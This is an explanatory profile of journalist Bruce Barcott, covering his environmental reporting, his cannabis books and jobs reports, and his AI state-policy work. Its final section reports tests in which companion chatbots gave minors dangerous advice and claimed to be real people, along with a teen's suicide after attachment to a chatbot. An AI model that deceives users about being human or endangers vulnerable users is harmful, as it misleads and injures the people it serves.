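# Bruce Barcott: from environmental journalism to writing about AI policy

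## Who is Bruce Barcott, and what did he write about the environment?

Bruce Barcott is an American journalist and author who has written about the environment, cannabis legalization, and laws on artificial intelligence, in that order. He covered the environment for about two decades. He then wrote *Weed the People* (2015), a book on legal marijuana, and became a senior editor at Leafly, a cannabis website. He now edits and writes for the Transparency Coalition, a Seattle-area nonprofit that supports AI bills in US state legislatures.

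He began as a writer and editor at *Seattle Weekly*, an alternative newspaper. The Guggenheim Foundation's profile, *Bruce Barcott*, dates his time there from 1989 to 1997, while Wikipedia gives ten years. While at the paper he compiled *Northwest Passages* (1994), an anthology of writing about the Pacific Northwest that ranges, per its subtitle, "from Coyote Tales to Roadside Attractions". Alan Durning (2004), writing for the Seattle research group Sightline, called it the best collection of Northwest writing so far, and in 2007 the Pacific Northwest Historians' Guild picked it as the best modern one.

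*The Measure of a Mountain* (1997), the first book Barcott wrote himself, is about Mount Rainier, the glacier-covered volcano near Seattle and Tacoma. He circled the mountain by car and then on foot, and he combines what he saw with its geology, its wildlife and the deaths of climbers, the "terror" of the subtitle, *Beauty and Terror on Mount Rainier*. The Guggenheim Foundation says the book won the Washington State Governor's Book Award, presumably the same prize that the Bainbridge Public Library's *Bruce Barcott* calls the Washington State Governor's Award. Shelf Awareness' *Book Brahmins* (2008), an author questionnaire, mentions a tenth-anniversary edition.

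He then wrote mainly for magazines, especially *Outside*, where he was a contributing editor. He went to Baja California in 1999 for "Love and Death and the Leviathan's Lair," about a proposed salt works that threatened a gray whale nursery. He went to Hawaii for "Soaked" (2002), about his search for the wettest place on Earth. Other articles listed by the Guggenheim Foundation cover grizzly poaching, genetically altered seed, religious environmentalism and the European bee-eater, a bird. The salt works story seems most like his later work, because his two best-known pieces of environmental writing are also about a large industrial interest and the permits it needed.

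### The Clean Air Act story

Barcott's first cover story for the *New York Times Magazine*, *Changing All the Rules*, ran on April 4, 2004. It is more than 8,000 words long and covers new-source review, a part of the Clean Air Act that, he concedes early on, most Americans had never heard of.

New-source review grew out of a compromise in the Clean Air Act. When Congress passed the act in 1970, it applied the toughest standards only to new plants, because refitting every old one at once would have cost too much. Many companies then kept patching up their old plants instead of building cleaner ones. Congress added new-source review in 1977 to stop this. An old plant could keep running unchanged, but an owner who modified it substantially had to install the best available pollution controls at the same time. Routine maintenance did not count as modification. Because new controls for a coal-fired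 plant could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, the definition of routine maintenance mattered a great deal.

For most of two decades the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) hardly checked whether power companies were complying. In late 1996 Bruce Buckheit, who had recently taken over its air-enforcement division, read a newspaper article predicting that deregulation would increase coal burning in the Midwest, and began to wonder about the permits. "There weren't any," he told Barcott. His investigators asked the companies for lists of their big capital projects and then for the internal memos that justified them. A department that wants money from management has to explain what the money will do, and former EPA officials told Barcott that the paperwork showed violations across the whole industry.

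In November 1999 the Justice Department sued seven utilities. One of them, Tampa Electric, soon agreed to spend more than $1 billion on pollution controls and pay a $3.5 million penalty, and several others opened talks. The talks failed after George W. Bush became president. "We were 80 percent of the way done with seven or eight companies," Buckheit said, "and one by one they just walked away." The companies had little reason to keep negotiating because they knew the new administration was rewriting the rule they were accused of breaking.

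The rewriting came in two parts. The EPA announced the first on a Friday in November 2002, with no cameras in the room. Among other things, it gave utilities that installed new controls a ten-year exemption from further upgrades. The second part, in August 2003, limited how much a company could spend on a generating unit and still call the work routine maintenance. Sylvia Lowrance, a senior EPA enforcement official, had looked at years of data from real plants and proposed a yearly limit of 0.75 percent of the unit's value. The final rule set the limit at 20 percent of the unit's replacement cost. For a unit worth $1 billion, the yearly limit would be $200 million instead of $7.5 million. Nearly everything the government had sued over in 1999 would have been legal under the new limit, and the EPA dropped its investigations of 70 companies.

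Barcott argues that the administration got rid of new-source review because it was about to succeed. President Bush had told power-plant workers in Michigan that the old rules discouraged companies from updating their equipment. Barcott counters with documents showing that an Energy Department official had asked a lobbyist what he would put in a national energy policy "if you were King, or Il Duce". Christie Whitman, Bush's own head of the EPA, had also warned Vice President Dick Cheney in a memo that "the real issue for industry is the enforcement cases". The timing and the memos are strong evidence that the lawsuits drove the policy.

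Some parts of the argument are weaker. Top environmental officials in the administration declined to talk to Barcott, so its defense rests on an anonymous EPA adviser and a trade-association spokesman, who said that utilities had asked for guidance for years and got lawsuits instead. Barcott answers the spokesman with a 1990 letter in which an industry lawyer, Henry Nickel, complained that any repair would now trigger the rule unless EPA staff found it to be routine. Barcott takes this as proof that the industry understood the rule. But the letter also suggests that a company couldn't be sure whether a repair would trigger the rule until an official decided, which is close to the spokesman's complaint. The forecast of an extra 7 million tons of sulfur dioxide a year by 2020 came from the American Lung Association and environmental groups, which were campaigning against the change.

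His claim that the old regulations "now exist in name only" turned out to be too pessimistic. As the article reports, a federal appeals court had already put the maintenance rule on hold on Christmas Eve 2003, two days before it was due to take effect. *State of New York v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) recounts that the same court upheld part of the 2002 package and struck down part of it in 2005. In that 2006 decision, the court unanimously struck down the maintenance rule as well, according to Environmental Protection's *Appeals Court Rejects Administration's New Source Review Changes* (2006). The Clean Air Act covers "any physical change" that increases emissions, and the court said that the EPA's reading could stand "only in a Humpty Dumpty world", a line quoted in BuildingGreen's *Court Finds Against Bush Relaxation of Clean Air Act*. The Supreme Court declined to take the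 case in April 2007, as WIMS reported in *Supreme Court Denies Hearing Air Equipment Replacement Case* (2007). The 20 percent limit therefore never took effect, but it had already helped to derail investigations and settlements, which was a real loss.

Durning called the article the most-discussed environmental news story of its week and found its contents "depressingly familiar". He also found some encouragement in it, reasoning that an administration that has to hide a policy in technical language must think voters would dislike it. Durning first wrote that the rule hardly mattered in the Northwest and corrected himself three weeks later, which suggests that hardly anyone was following it. In 2005 the Society of Environmental Journalists gave Barcott first place for explanatory reporting in print, ahead of a twelve-person *National Geographic* team that covered global climate change. The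 society's quarterly, *SEJournal* (2005), reported 240 entries across all categories that year.

### The Last Flight of the Scarlet Macaw

*The Last Flight of the Scarlet Macaw* (2008) grew out of an article for *Outside*. It follows Sharon Matola, an American former lion tamer who went to Belize in 1982 to work on a nature documentary and stayed to found the Belize Zoo. In 1999 Matola learned of a plan to dam the Macal River at Chalillo, in a remote valley where the country's last 200 or so scarlet macaws nested. She spent the next six years fighting it.

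The company behind the dam was Fortis, of Newfoundland, Canada. One Fortis subsidiary was the only supplier of electricity in Belize, and another was to build the dam. The government of Belize backed the plan, and the judges who later heard the case set out its reasons with some sympathy in *Belize Alliance of Conservation Non-Governmental Organizations v. The Department of the Environment* (2004). Belize had no oil. It bought much of its power from Mexico under a contract due to end in 2008, at prices that rose fivefold at peak times, and households paid about twice as much for electricity as those in Guatemala and Mexico. An existing hydroelectric plant downstream had no reservoir and produced little in the dry season. The new dam, 49.5 meters high, would store water for that plant and for a small new 7.3-megawatt plant.

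The dam would flood nearly ten square kilometers of river valley. That area was small compared with the neighboring national park, but macaws, tapirs and rare crocodiles depended on the floodplain. The company's consultants had commissioned a wildlife study from the Natural History Museum in London, and its findings were damning. Alastair Rogers, a British officer who had led five scientific expeditions to the area and helped edit the study, wrote to every member of the government's review committee that "no effective mitigation measures would be possible". The committee, ten of whose twelve members were civil servants, approved the dam by 11 votes to 1.

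Matola wrote letters to officials and newspapers, took the protest to Newfoundland, and gained the support of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. According to Kirkus Reviews, officials retaliated by planning a garbage dump next to her zoo, and she defeated the plan. Meanwhile, a coalition of Belizean conservation groups went to court, losing before the chief justice in 2002 and the Court of Appeal in 2003. It then took the case to the Privy Council in London, which was Belize's final court of appeal at the time.

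The judges there had to decide whether the environmental assessment, some 1,500 pages long, was good enough for officials to rely on. Lord Hoffmann, writing for the majority, said that whether the dam was a good idea was a political question for an elected government. The coalition's best argument was that the assessment wrongly identified the valley floor at the dam site as granite. Andre Cho, a government geologist, doubted the assessment, went to the site with a pick and hammer, and found sandstone. An independent survey proved him right in May 2002, but the opponents did not see it until shortly before the final hearing, almost two years later.

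The coalition lost again on January 29, 2004, by three votes to two, The Independent reported. The Privy Council majority concluded that the error made no real difference, because the engineers had designed the dam around laboratory tests of the rock's strength and permeability, whatever its name, and Cho himself had voted for the project. Lord Walker dissented "respectfully but profoundly". He thought the dam's foundations were central to the assessment, and found that the government and the company had failed in their duty to give documents to the courts at three successive hearings. In NRDC's statement on the ruling, *Split London Court Decision Allows Controversial Belize Dam Project to Proceed*, the coalition's chairman said the geology could mean life or death for 12,000 people downstream. None of the geologists whose evidence Lord Hoffmann reviewed had called the site unsuitable for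 a dam. The dam went into service in 2005, and its reservoir covered the nests.

Barcott's book is the story of a defeat, and reviewers liked how he told it. It made the cover of the *New York Times Book Review*, whose critic called it "thrilling", according to Random House's page for *The Last Flight of the Scarlet Macaw* (2009). *Library Journal* named it one of the best books of 2008. In the ornithology journal *The Auk*, Gerald Niemi (2009) compared it to a John Grisham novel and said Barcott had done "a masterful job". Orion's reviewer described it as a profile of a colorful local hero that becomes a detective story about halfway through, as the dam's flaws come to light. Laura Browning, in *The Story of a Bird, a Woman, and Giving a Dam*, warned that the book is "mostly about dams", though she thought Barcott had made a small one exciting. Kirkus Reviews found it "engrossing but sad"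 and named no faults.

A more skeptical reader might have raised two objections. The first is that scarlet macaws are not endangered as a species, as Kirkus Reviews itself points out. Matola was trying to save only the Belizean population, though the title may suggest more. (Lord Hoffmann wrongly wrote that only about 1,000 of the birds were left in the world.) The second is about whether anyone acted in bad faith. Kirkus credits the campaign with exposing "geological deceptions", while the Privy Council majority saw an honest mistake that did no harm. Lord Walker's dissent is the best support for the harsher view, but he condemned the withholding of documents, not the original error, which he called unexplained.

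In *Saga details struggle to halt dam in Belize*, Christine Thomas (2008) quotes Barcott's admission that the state of the planet sometimes tempts him "to throw up my hands and say to hell with it".

### Fellowships and *Blood in the Water*

Barcott held a Ted Scripps Fellowship in Environmental Journalism at the University of Colorado in 2006 and stayed on to teach there. According to Seattle Weekly, he had just moved back to the Northwest when he won a Guggenheim Fellowship in nonfiction, which NRDC's author page *Bruce Barcott* dates to 2009.

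The Guggenheim fellowship was meant to help him finish *Blood in the Water*, a book about the sometimes violent struggle between Native Americans and white residents of the Pacific Northwest over salmon fishing rights. He planned to combine memoir, oral history and printed accounts, and he described the conflict to the Guggenheim Foundation as "one of the great civil rights struggles in American history". The book would have returned him to the region of his first two books, with the reporting experience he had gained from his third.

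The book seems never to have come out. An author biography from about 2015, AbeBooks' *Bruce Barcott*, names his earlier books and his new one, *Weed the People*, but not this one. The bookseller ThriftBooks doesn't list it under his name either. There is no record of why he dropped it, if he did.

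## What did he write about cannabis legalization?

On November 6, 2012, voters in Washington and Colorado made their states the first to legalize recreational marijuana for adults. The measures passed by margins of ten percentage points, according to Fortune (2013). Federal law still banned the drug and listed it in Schedule I alongside heroin and LSD, so the two states had to license and tax shops whose sales would be illegal under federal law.

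### *Weed the People*

Barcott nearly voted against legalizing cannabis in Washington. He disliked cannabis culture and worried about drugged driving and teenagers getting hold of the drug. According to Seattle magazine's *New Book Traces the Evolution of Pot Legalization in Washington and Colorado* (2015), a friend who favored legalization browbeat him into doing some research. The number of arrests for possession, and the racial bias in them, persuaded him to vote yes. After the measure passed, he began to wonder, "What in the world have we done?" BCB, a podcast producer on Bainbridge Island, near Seattle, reported when his book came out that he had spent two years looking for an answer.

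*Weed the People* (2015), published by Time Books, reports on the new industry and describes how Barcott changed his mind. He visited growers, dispensaries and trade shows in the two states and got a medical marijuana card. He still called himself a "pot skeptic" when he went to Denver in April 2014 for the Cannabis Cup, a convention run by the magazine *High Times*. By the time the book came out, he was vaping a couple of times a month and had come to think of marijuana as a mild intoxicant that the law should treat like alcohol.

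Barcott describes the convention in *At the Cannabis Cup* (2015), an excerpt that ran in *Fortune*, which had the same owner as his publisher. About 37,000 people came each day, and he estimated that tickets and booths brought in around $7 million. He turned down the free samples so he could keep working. At 4:20 p.m. on April 20, almost everyone around him lit up, and twenty minutes later many were lying down. He saw no fights in two days.

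In the excerpt, Barcott also makes his main argument about risk, that people should judge marijuana alongside other intoxicants. Two recent deaths in Colorado had made headlines: a college student fell from a balcony after eating a cannabis cookie, and a man who had eaten cannabis candy shot and killed his wife. Barcott raised both cases with Tripp Keber, the head of an edibles company called Dixie. Keber said that the student's blood level was equivalent to "a couple glasses of wine" and asked how many people alcohol had killed the weekend before. That night Barcott looked for figures and found a Justice Department estimate that alcohol played a part in a third to half of American murders. There were 14,196 homicides in 2013, so even the lower share works out at one alcohol-related killing about every two hours. He did not conclude from this that students should get high instead of drunk.

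That is reasonable, but far more Americans drink than use marijuana, so the totals don't show which drug is more dangerous to the person taking it. Legal marijuana might also add to drinking instead of replacing it. The excerpt leaves out the doses. According to Nieman Reports' *Why Cannabis Coverage Needs to be a Serious Beat*, the student's cookie contained 65 milligrams of THC, the main intoxicant in marijuana. State officials later recommended about 5 milligrams for a first serving.

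Barcott covered the health risks at greater length in *The Great Pot Experiment*, a *Time* cover story of May 25, 2015, which he wrote with Michael Scherer, the magazine's Washington bureau chief, and adapted in part from the book. The article explains that the brain makes its own cannabis-like compounds, which calm overexcited nerve cells and help regulate pain, mood and memory. THC acts on the same receptors as these compounds. Few of those receptors are in the part of the brain that controls breathing, which is why a marijuana overdose, unlike a heroin overdose, generally can't kill. But the same system also helps the adolescent brain strengthen some connections and prune others, and frequent marijuana smoking floods the system during that process.

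The article opens with an experiment in which Yasmin Hurd, a researcher in New York, gave THC to adolescent rats, waited a month for it to clear, and then bred them. The offspring had never had the drug, but when Hurd made them work harder for a dose of heroin, they pressed the lever more than twice as often as rats whose parents hadn't been given THC. Nobody knows whether anything similar happens in people. Barcott and Scherer conclude that marijuana seems relatively harmless for adults in moderation and risky for anyone under 21, and they report that it can bring on schizophrenia earlier in people with a family history of mental illness. They also point out that under federal law, a Schedule I drug officially has no medical benefit, and that the restrictions on such drugs make it very hard for scientists to find out whether they have any.

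On policing, Barcott contrasts Washington and Colorado with Louisiana. According to Weinberg's *Cannabis capitalism* (2015), he devotes a chapter to Louisiana's harsh marijuana laws and their use against Black residents. Kirkus Reviews (2015) reports his finding that in the two states that had legalized, crime had fallen rather than risen as feared, and racial injustice and wasteful prosecutions had dropped dramatically. Prosecutions fall almost automatically when a state legalizes possession. The claim about crime is weaker because he had about a year of figures at most, since Colorado's first recreational shops opened in January 2014 and reviewers had the book by early 2015.

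Barcott's conclusions about the cannabis business mostly concern licensing. In an interview with the trade magazine Marijuana Venture, he explained that Colorado had already regulated its medical marijuana shops, so it could give the first recreational licenses to owners whose records it knew. Washington had not regulated its medical shops, and it chose licensees by lottery. More than 330 people held retail licenses there, but only a little over a hundred shops had opened. Barcott called the unused licenses "ghost licenses", held by people with no retail experience or no hope of financing. "I think fairness overwhelmed us," he said, and he urged other states to score applicants on their experience. He also wanted medical dispensaries to follow the same state rules as other shops, partly so that patients could trust the labels and untaxed sellers could not undercut licensed shops.

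Colorado ended up with the larger industry, but a state that rewards experience favors people already in the business, and few of them were Black. In an article he later co-wrote, Barcott put Black ownership of cannabis companies at under 2 percent and called the gap "far too wide".

Kirkus Reviews called the book "engaging" and "useful" and found it entirely earnest apart from a "silly title". Seattle magazine thought it "very funny". Groover (2015), in the Seattle weekly *The Stranger*, disagreed, complaining of a "rudimentary history" and "tired jokes" about stoners, but called it an "accessible primer" for people who had not been paying attention. It seems to have been a book for newcomers, as Barcott himself had been two years earlier.

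### Leafly and the Cannabis Jobs Report

Barcott told Marijuana Venture that he hoped to keep writing about legal marijuana. By March 2016 he was writing for Leafly, a Seattle website where people look up cannabis products and the shops that sell them. He stayed until March 2023. As senior editor he oversaw news, investigations and feature projects, according to Leafly. Robertson (2023) writes in *Marijuana tech firm Leafly pivots from news journalism to consumer content* that Barcott led the editorial team for seven years.

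He also wrote more than 360 articles for the site. Many were short news items about events such as the opening of Iowa's first dispensaries or the eviction of a 78-year-old medical marijuana patient. Others were explainers. In December 2016 he told readers that a new federal notice confirmed that CBD oil, a cannabis extract that doesn't make people high, was illegal even if it came from hemp, and asked whether the notice was legal. In 2018 he wrote a guide for places that had just legalized cannabis. Its summary on Leafly begins, "Relax. It's not failing."

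He created, produced and hosted the podcast *The Roll-Up*, according to Startup Hustle's *Roll up with Leafly*. Nearly every Friday, he and other Leafly editors discussed the week's cannabis news, with jokes. The show had reached episode 216 by November 2021. In Leafly's *The Roll-Up #31* (2018), he talked with Bernard Noble, who had just left prison after serving eight years for two joints.

Barcott was the principal author of Leafly's annual Cannabis Jobs Report, probably his most widely used work there. Barcott, Downs and Chant (2020) explain in the *2020 Cannabis Jobs Report* that Leafly started it because government economists left state-legal cannabis jobs out of their employment reports, on the grounds that the drug was illegal under federal law. Federal statisticians later gave the industry job codes, but these were little help because they grouped marijuana shops with art supply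 stores and hot tub dealers.

Leafly worked with Whitney Economics, a cannabis consulting firm, to estimate how many people the industry employed. They built a model from each state's sales and tax figures, business licenses and, where they existed, permits for individual workers. They then showed the estimates to business owners, trade associations and other industry experts, and adjusted them. The estimates count full-time equivalent jobs, so two half-time workers count as one. The total was 243,700 in January 2020. Barcott, Whitney and Bailey (2021) reported in *The US cannabis industry now supports 321,000 full-time jobs* that it was 321,000 a year later, and in January 2022 it was 428,059.

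These totals include growers and shop assistants, but also accountants, lawyers, security guards and builders who work for cannabis companies, as well as jobs in lobbying and cannabis media, according to Cannabis Business Executive's *How many jobs are in America's legal cannabis industry?* (2022). Barcott's own job in cannabis media presumably counted. Counting so broadly makes some of the comparisons misleading. According to the 2021 article, legal cannabis had more than twice as many workers as there were dentists, but a fair comparison would also count dental hygienists, receptionists and dental equipment makers.

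In the 2020 article, Barcott and his co-authors also clearly explain how rule changes reduced the count of legal cannabis jobs in California and Michigan, two of the biggest markets. California had let its caregiver law expire, which moved an estimated 8,000 jobs from legal to illegal status. Michigan's new licensing system had done the same to hundreds of dispensaries. Barcott and his colleagues call these "technical job losses", which a reader could easily have mistaken for a slump, and expect the jobs to return within two years as the states issue more licenses. Their explanation held up well in Michigan. A year later, Barcott put the state's total at 18,078, about double the previous figure, and told Michigan Public (2021) that 2020 had been "the big bang" for the state's legal industry.

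The article is less careful about applying the same reasoning to job gains. An existing job can enter the count when a dealer gets a license, just as one can leave it when a law expires. The article notes that legal shops were still drawing customers away from illegal sellers, yet it says the industry "created" 33,700 jobs that year. Some of that work must already have existed in the illegal market.

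The forecasts were too optimistic. Leafly expected the boom to last until at least 2025, when annual sales would be near $45 billion (*Leafly Releases 6th Annual Cannabis Jobs Report*, press release in mg Magazine). In 2025, Whitney Economics and a new partner, Vangst, counted 425,002 jobs, slightly fewer than in 2022, and put sales at $30.1 billion (*U.S. Legal Cannabis Industry Supports 425,002 Full-Time Equivalent Jobs*, The Marijuana Herald, 2025).

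### News paid for by the cannabis trade

Leafly made its money by selling advertising and technology services to the cannabis businesses that Barcott's newsroom covered. It also had a political goal, telling applicants in *Information Content Editor*, a job advertisement for its news site, that it was "driving the industry towards a fully legal, regulated, and destigmatized future".

The jobs report served both aims. When the 2022 edition came out, Leafly's chief executive, Yoko Miyashita, used it to call for federal legalization and for an "inclusive and profitable cannabis industry". Leafly had become a publicly traded company that same month, which gave it another reason to favor a high estimate. Michigan Public understandably called Barcott a "Leafly spokesman", since he was presenting his employer's estimate of the size of its own market.

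Other work raises the same problem. In 2016 Barcott wrote five tips for cannabis companies on lowering their federal taxes, which is more trade advice than news. The NorCal Cannabis Company sponsored an episode of *The Roll-Up* about why Los Angeles had so few legal cannabis stores. Leafly also argued in a report that towns that refused to allow legal cannabis were helping illegal sellers. That may well be true, but Leafly would want people to believe it because it sells advertising to legal shops.

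Leafly was not unusual in this. Until a few years before Barcott joined, most cannabis coverage came from advocacy publications such as *High Times* and from alternative weeklies, according to Nieman Reports. It quoted a journalism professor's call for "sharp arm's-length journalism". Nieman Lab's *As opinions shift, a new wave of cannabis-focused sites hopes more advertisers* (2016) found that even *The Denver Post*'s cannabis site took advertising from marijuana businesses. Cannabis Wire, a smaller outlet, planned to fund itself through subscriptions instead, but it intended to sell them to people in the industry.

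Leafly's main safeguard was disclosure. It published its data sources and said it had adjusted its estimates after talking to business owners and trade associations. Readers can see where bias could have entered, but not how much did, because the articles don't give the unadjusted estimates. The 2025 count offers some reassurance because it was similar and was done without Leafly, although the same economics firm produced it. Barcott and his colleagues also published stories the industry would not have welcomed, including reports on layoffs, a vaping health crisis and the figures on Black ownership. Neither he nor Leafly seems to have publicly answered the conflict-of-interest question or described any rule that kept advertising staff out of the newsroom.

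Leafly eventually lost its newsroom because it depended on advertisers. In March 2023 it laid off about 40 people, 21 percent of its staff, though its revenue had risen 10 percent the year before, to $47.4 million, according to MJBizDaily's *Marijuana tech firm Leafly lays off 40 workers as annual revenue rises* (2023). Miyashita told the staff in a letter that clients had cut their advertising, according to Black Cannabis Magazine's *Leafly Cuts Journalism Department and Announces Layoffs Amid Challenging Cannabis Industry*. Leafly replaced its journalism with articles to help people choose products. Ben Adlin, a former Leafly editor and *Roll-Up* host, said the site had mattered because it "took cannabis journalism seriously" when mainstream outlets didn't, and that it now apparently saw more money in being "the Yelp of weed".

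In *Cannabis News Site Leafly Pivots Away from Current Events*, Schroyer counts Barcott among those laid off, while Robertson writes only that Barcott announced he was leaving. Barcott wrote in his Twitter farewell on March 17, "The departure is amicable, the future bright."

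## How did he come to AI policy, and what does he do at the Transparency Coalition?

In August 2025, in the first issue of his newsletter, *The AI Humanist*, Barcott described his initial reaction to artificial intelligence: "Hated it. Ignored it." He had hoped it would disappear as quickly as Quibi, a streaming service that lasted less than a year. But he wrote that he had since spent two years in AI policy, working with a nonprofit to inform lawmakers and create safeguards.

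The nonprofit is the Transparency Coalition, and no source gives the date he joined. Two years before August 2025 would be the summer of 2023, a few months after he left Leafly. But GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, still described the coalition as new in April 2024. He may have joined very early, or he may have rounded up to two years.

Barcott is Editorial Lead at the Transparency Coalition, according to his newsletter and the coalition's staff page, *TCAI Experts*, though some descriptions call him its editorial director. The staff page describes his job as making AI accessible to non-technical readers, which is roughly what he did for the Clean Air Act in 2004.

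### The coalition and its aims

Rob Eleveld and Jai Jaisimha, two Seattle technology executives, came up with the idea for the coalition beside a campfire on Whidbey Island. Eleveld, a former Navy submarine officer, had run Ekata, an identity-verification company that Mastercard bought in 2021. Jaisimha has a doctorate in electrical engineering and had worked at Microsoft, Amazon and RealNetworks. He told GeekWire he had become concerned about "the sloppy nature of data collection practices" and about exaggerated promises of what AI could do. Eleveld and his wife provided the first funding.

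The founders' main concern was training data, the text, images and other material that an AI model learns from. They wanted state lawmakers to agree on standard definitions, make developers disclose what they train on, and provide for audits of those disclosures. They also wanted an opt-in rule requiring developers to get permission before using personal data or copyrighted work.

The opt-in rule is the most ambitious of these. If developers had to pay for licenses, Eleveld said, training data would become "part of your cost of goods". He expected companies to respond by building smaller systems for particular jobs, such as detecting pancreatic cancer, instead of systems meant to answer any question. He thought this would be better for society because people could trace a system's outputs back to its data. Disclosure alone wouldn't push companies toward smaller systems, since they could train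 on whatever they liked as long as they published a list. So from the start, the coalition wanted to change the kind of AI that companies could afford to build, as well as make them disclose their data.

The Transparency Coalition's agenda has since widened. The first principle on its *About us* page is now "Protect Citizens First, Starting with Kids", and copyright comes fourth. In 2025 it supported four Nebraska bills on children and technology. One of them, which had little to do with AI, would have required school boards to restrict students' phone use.

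The coalition has two legal parts, a charity for research and public education and the Transparency Coalition Action Fund, a nonprofit that can lobby more freely but can't offer donors a tax deduction. In May 2025 the coalition announced that Yoko Miyashita, Leafly's chief executive, had joined the charity's board. She had earlier been the top lawyer at the photo agency Getty Images, where she led an antitrust campaign against Google on behalf of creators. Barcott was already working in AI policy by then, and there is no evidence that she was involved in his move.

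### What the coalition publishes

The coalition posts an update on state AI bills every Friday and sends a monthly newsletter, *AI Spotlight*. It also publishes guides to particular bills, as well as trackers that follow similar bills across several states. In spring 2025, for example, its *in the news* page listed a plain-language guide to a New Mexico bill, a tracker of AI liability bills in ten states, and an article on what it means when California legislators put a bill "on suspense".

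Barcott presumably edits much of this, but crediting him with all of it would be wrong. The Transparency Coalition's *Learn* library lists two explainers under his name, both about data privacy.

The coalition's largest publication is probably its 2025 State AI Legislation Report, published on October 30, 2025. Its press release does not name an author. The 29-page report covers 73 new AI laws in 27 states, out of nearly 600 bills the coalition tracked that year. Fifteen states passed laws on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. Eight acted to keep human professionals in charge of health care. Illinois now requires community colleges to use human instructors, and California no longer lets defendants argue that an AI caused harm on its own.

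The coalition called the report the most comprehensive analysis to date, which is doubtful. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 144 laws from 1,208 bills for the year in its *2025 State of State AI Policy*. The coalition stopped counting in late October, but that can't explain much of the difference. MultiState found about twice as many bills and laws, so it probably defined AI laws more broadly. Neither number is wrong, but the coalition's figure of 73 new AI laws means little without its definition.

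### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

In June 2025 Barcott wrote *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, an article for the coalition's site about an open letter to Congress. The letter was about preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. A valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar the states from regulating a subject at all.

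The House had just passed a budget bill that would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems", with limited exceptions. Congress usually preempts state rules when it has a federal rule to replace them, but this bill didn't include one.

The letter asked the Senate to remove the ban. Its signers were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, from all 50 states. They argued that states can respond to new problems faster than Congress, that state laws can serve as models for federal ones, and that the ban was worded broadly enough to halt laws about much more than AI. They also pointed out that Congress had done little about the harm social media had done to children.

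Barcott's account of the letter is accurate. Pluribus News' *State lawmakers urge Congress to reject AI regulation moratorium* gives the same figures and lead authors. He discloses that the Transparency Coalition helped organize the effort, but he quotes nobody who supported the moratorium. In his 2004 article on the Clean Air Act, Barcott let an industry spokesman make his case before answering it with a document. Here he could have explained the worry that companies would have to follow a different set of rules in every state. That worry has some basis, since Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, found nearly 100 bills on chatbots alone in 2026 and described the rules as "increasingly fragmented".

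In a separate position statement on June 26, 2025, the Transparency Coalition called the ban a "gag order" and predicted "catastrophic consequences" for consumers. But it accepted that federal law would preempt state law once Congress had passed real AI legislation.

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The Transparency Coalition reported the vote that morning, with "huge thanks" to the two senators who had proposed the amendment. The letter may have helped, but a vote that lopsided must have had many causes.

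In November 2025, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans in Congress were circulating new preemption language. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous". Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, said a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which existing federal rules would override parts of laws like Colorado's AI Act. EPIC said the commission had no authority to do this either.

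These efforts had some effect even without a new statute. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In September, MultiState concluded in its *Weekly Updates* (2026) that federal threats had been ineffective and that no lawsuits had followed. That seems too strong given what happened in Colorado, though MultiState was right that other states kept passing laws.

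Proposals in Congress to preempt state AI laws have become much narrower. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI* reports that more than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the preemption plan. Obernolte and Trahan's current bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in only three areas: risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect state protections for minors.

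On November 19, 2026, Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", in which federal law sets a minimum and more protective state laws remain in force, Broadband Breakfast reports. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, so a version of this has a better chance of passing than the old ban did. It would give the signers of the 2025 letter most of what they wanted, although someone would still have to decide which state laws count as more protective.

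### Companion chatbots

The letter's signers said states needed to be free to respond to new harms. The best example became companion chatbots, AI programs designed to hold continuing, friend-like or romantic conversations with a user. In May 2025 the coalition published *AI companion chatbots are ramping up risks for kids*, a guide to what five states were doing about them, but Barcott's name is not on it.

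The guide begins with Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself after forming a romantic attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI. It then describes tests by a Stanford mental health laboratory and Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises parents. The testers found that companion chatbots often gave dangerous advice and claimed to be real people despite disclaimers, and that young users could easily get around the age checks. They concluded that nobody under 18 should use companion chatbots.

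The five states had chosen very different responses, and the milder ones have done better since.

| State | What the guide describes | What happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | Mental health chatbots must identify themselves as AI and may not show targeted ads | Already law when the guide appeared |
| California | Regular reminders that the chatbot is AI, a plan for suicidal users, and no rewards at unpredictable intervals | A companion chatbot law passed in 2025, and further limits followed in 2026 |
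| New York | Parental consent for minors, and a three-day block after a minor mentions self-harm | A milder version passed in the 2025 budget, and a stricter bill went to the governor in 2026 |
| North Carolina | A "duty of loyalty" to users, including a duty to prevent emotional dependence | No companion chatbot law |
| Minnesota | No recreational use by minors, with penalties of up to $5 million | No companion chatbot law |

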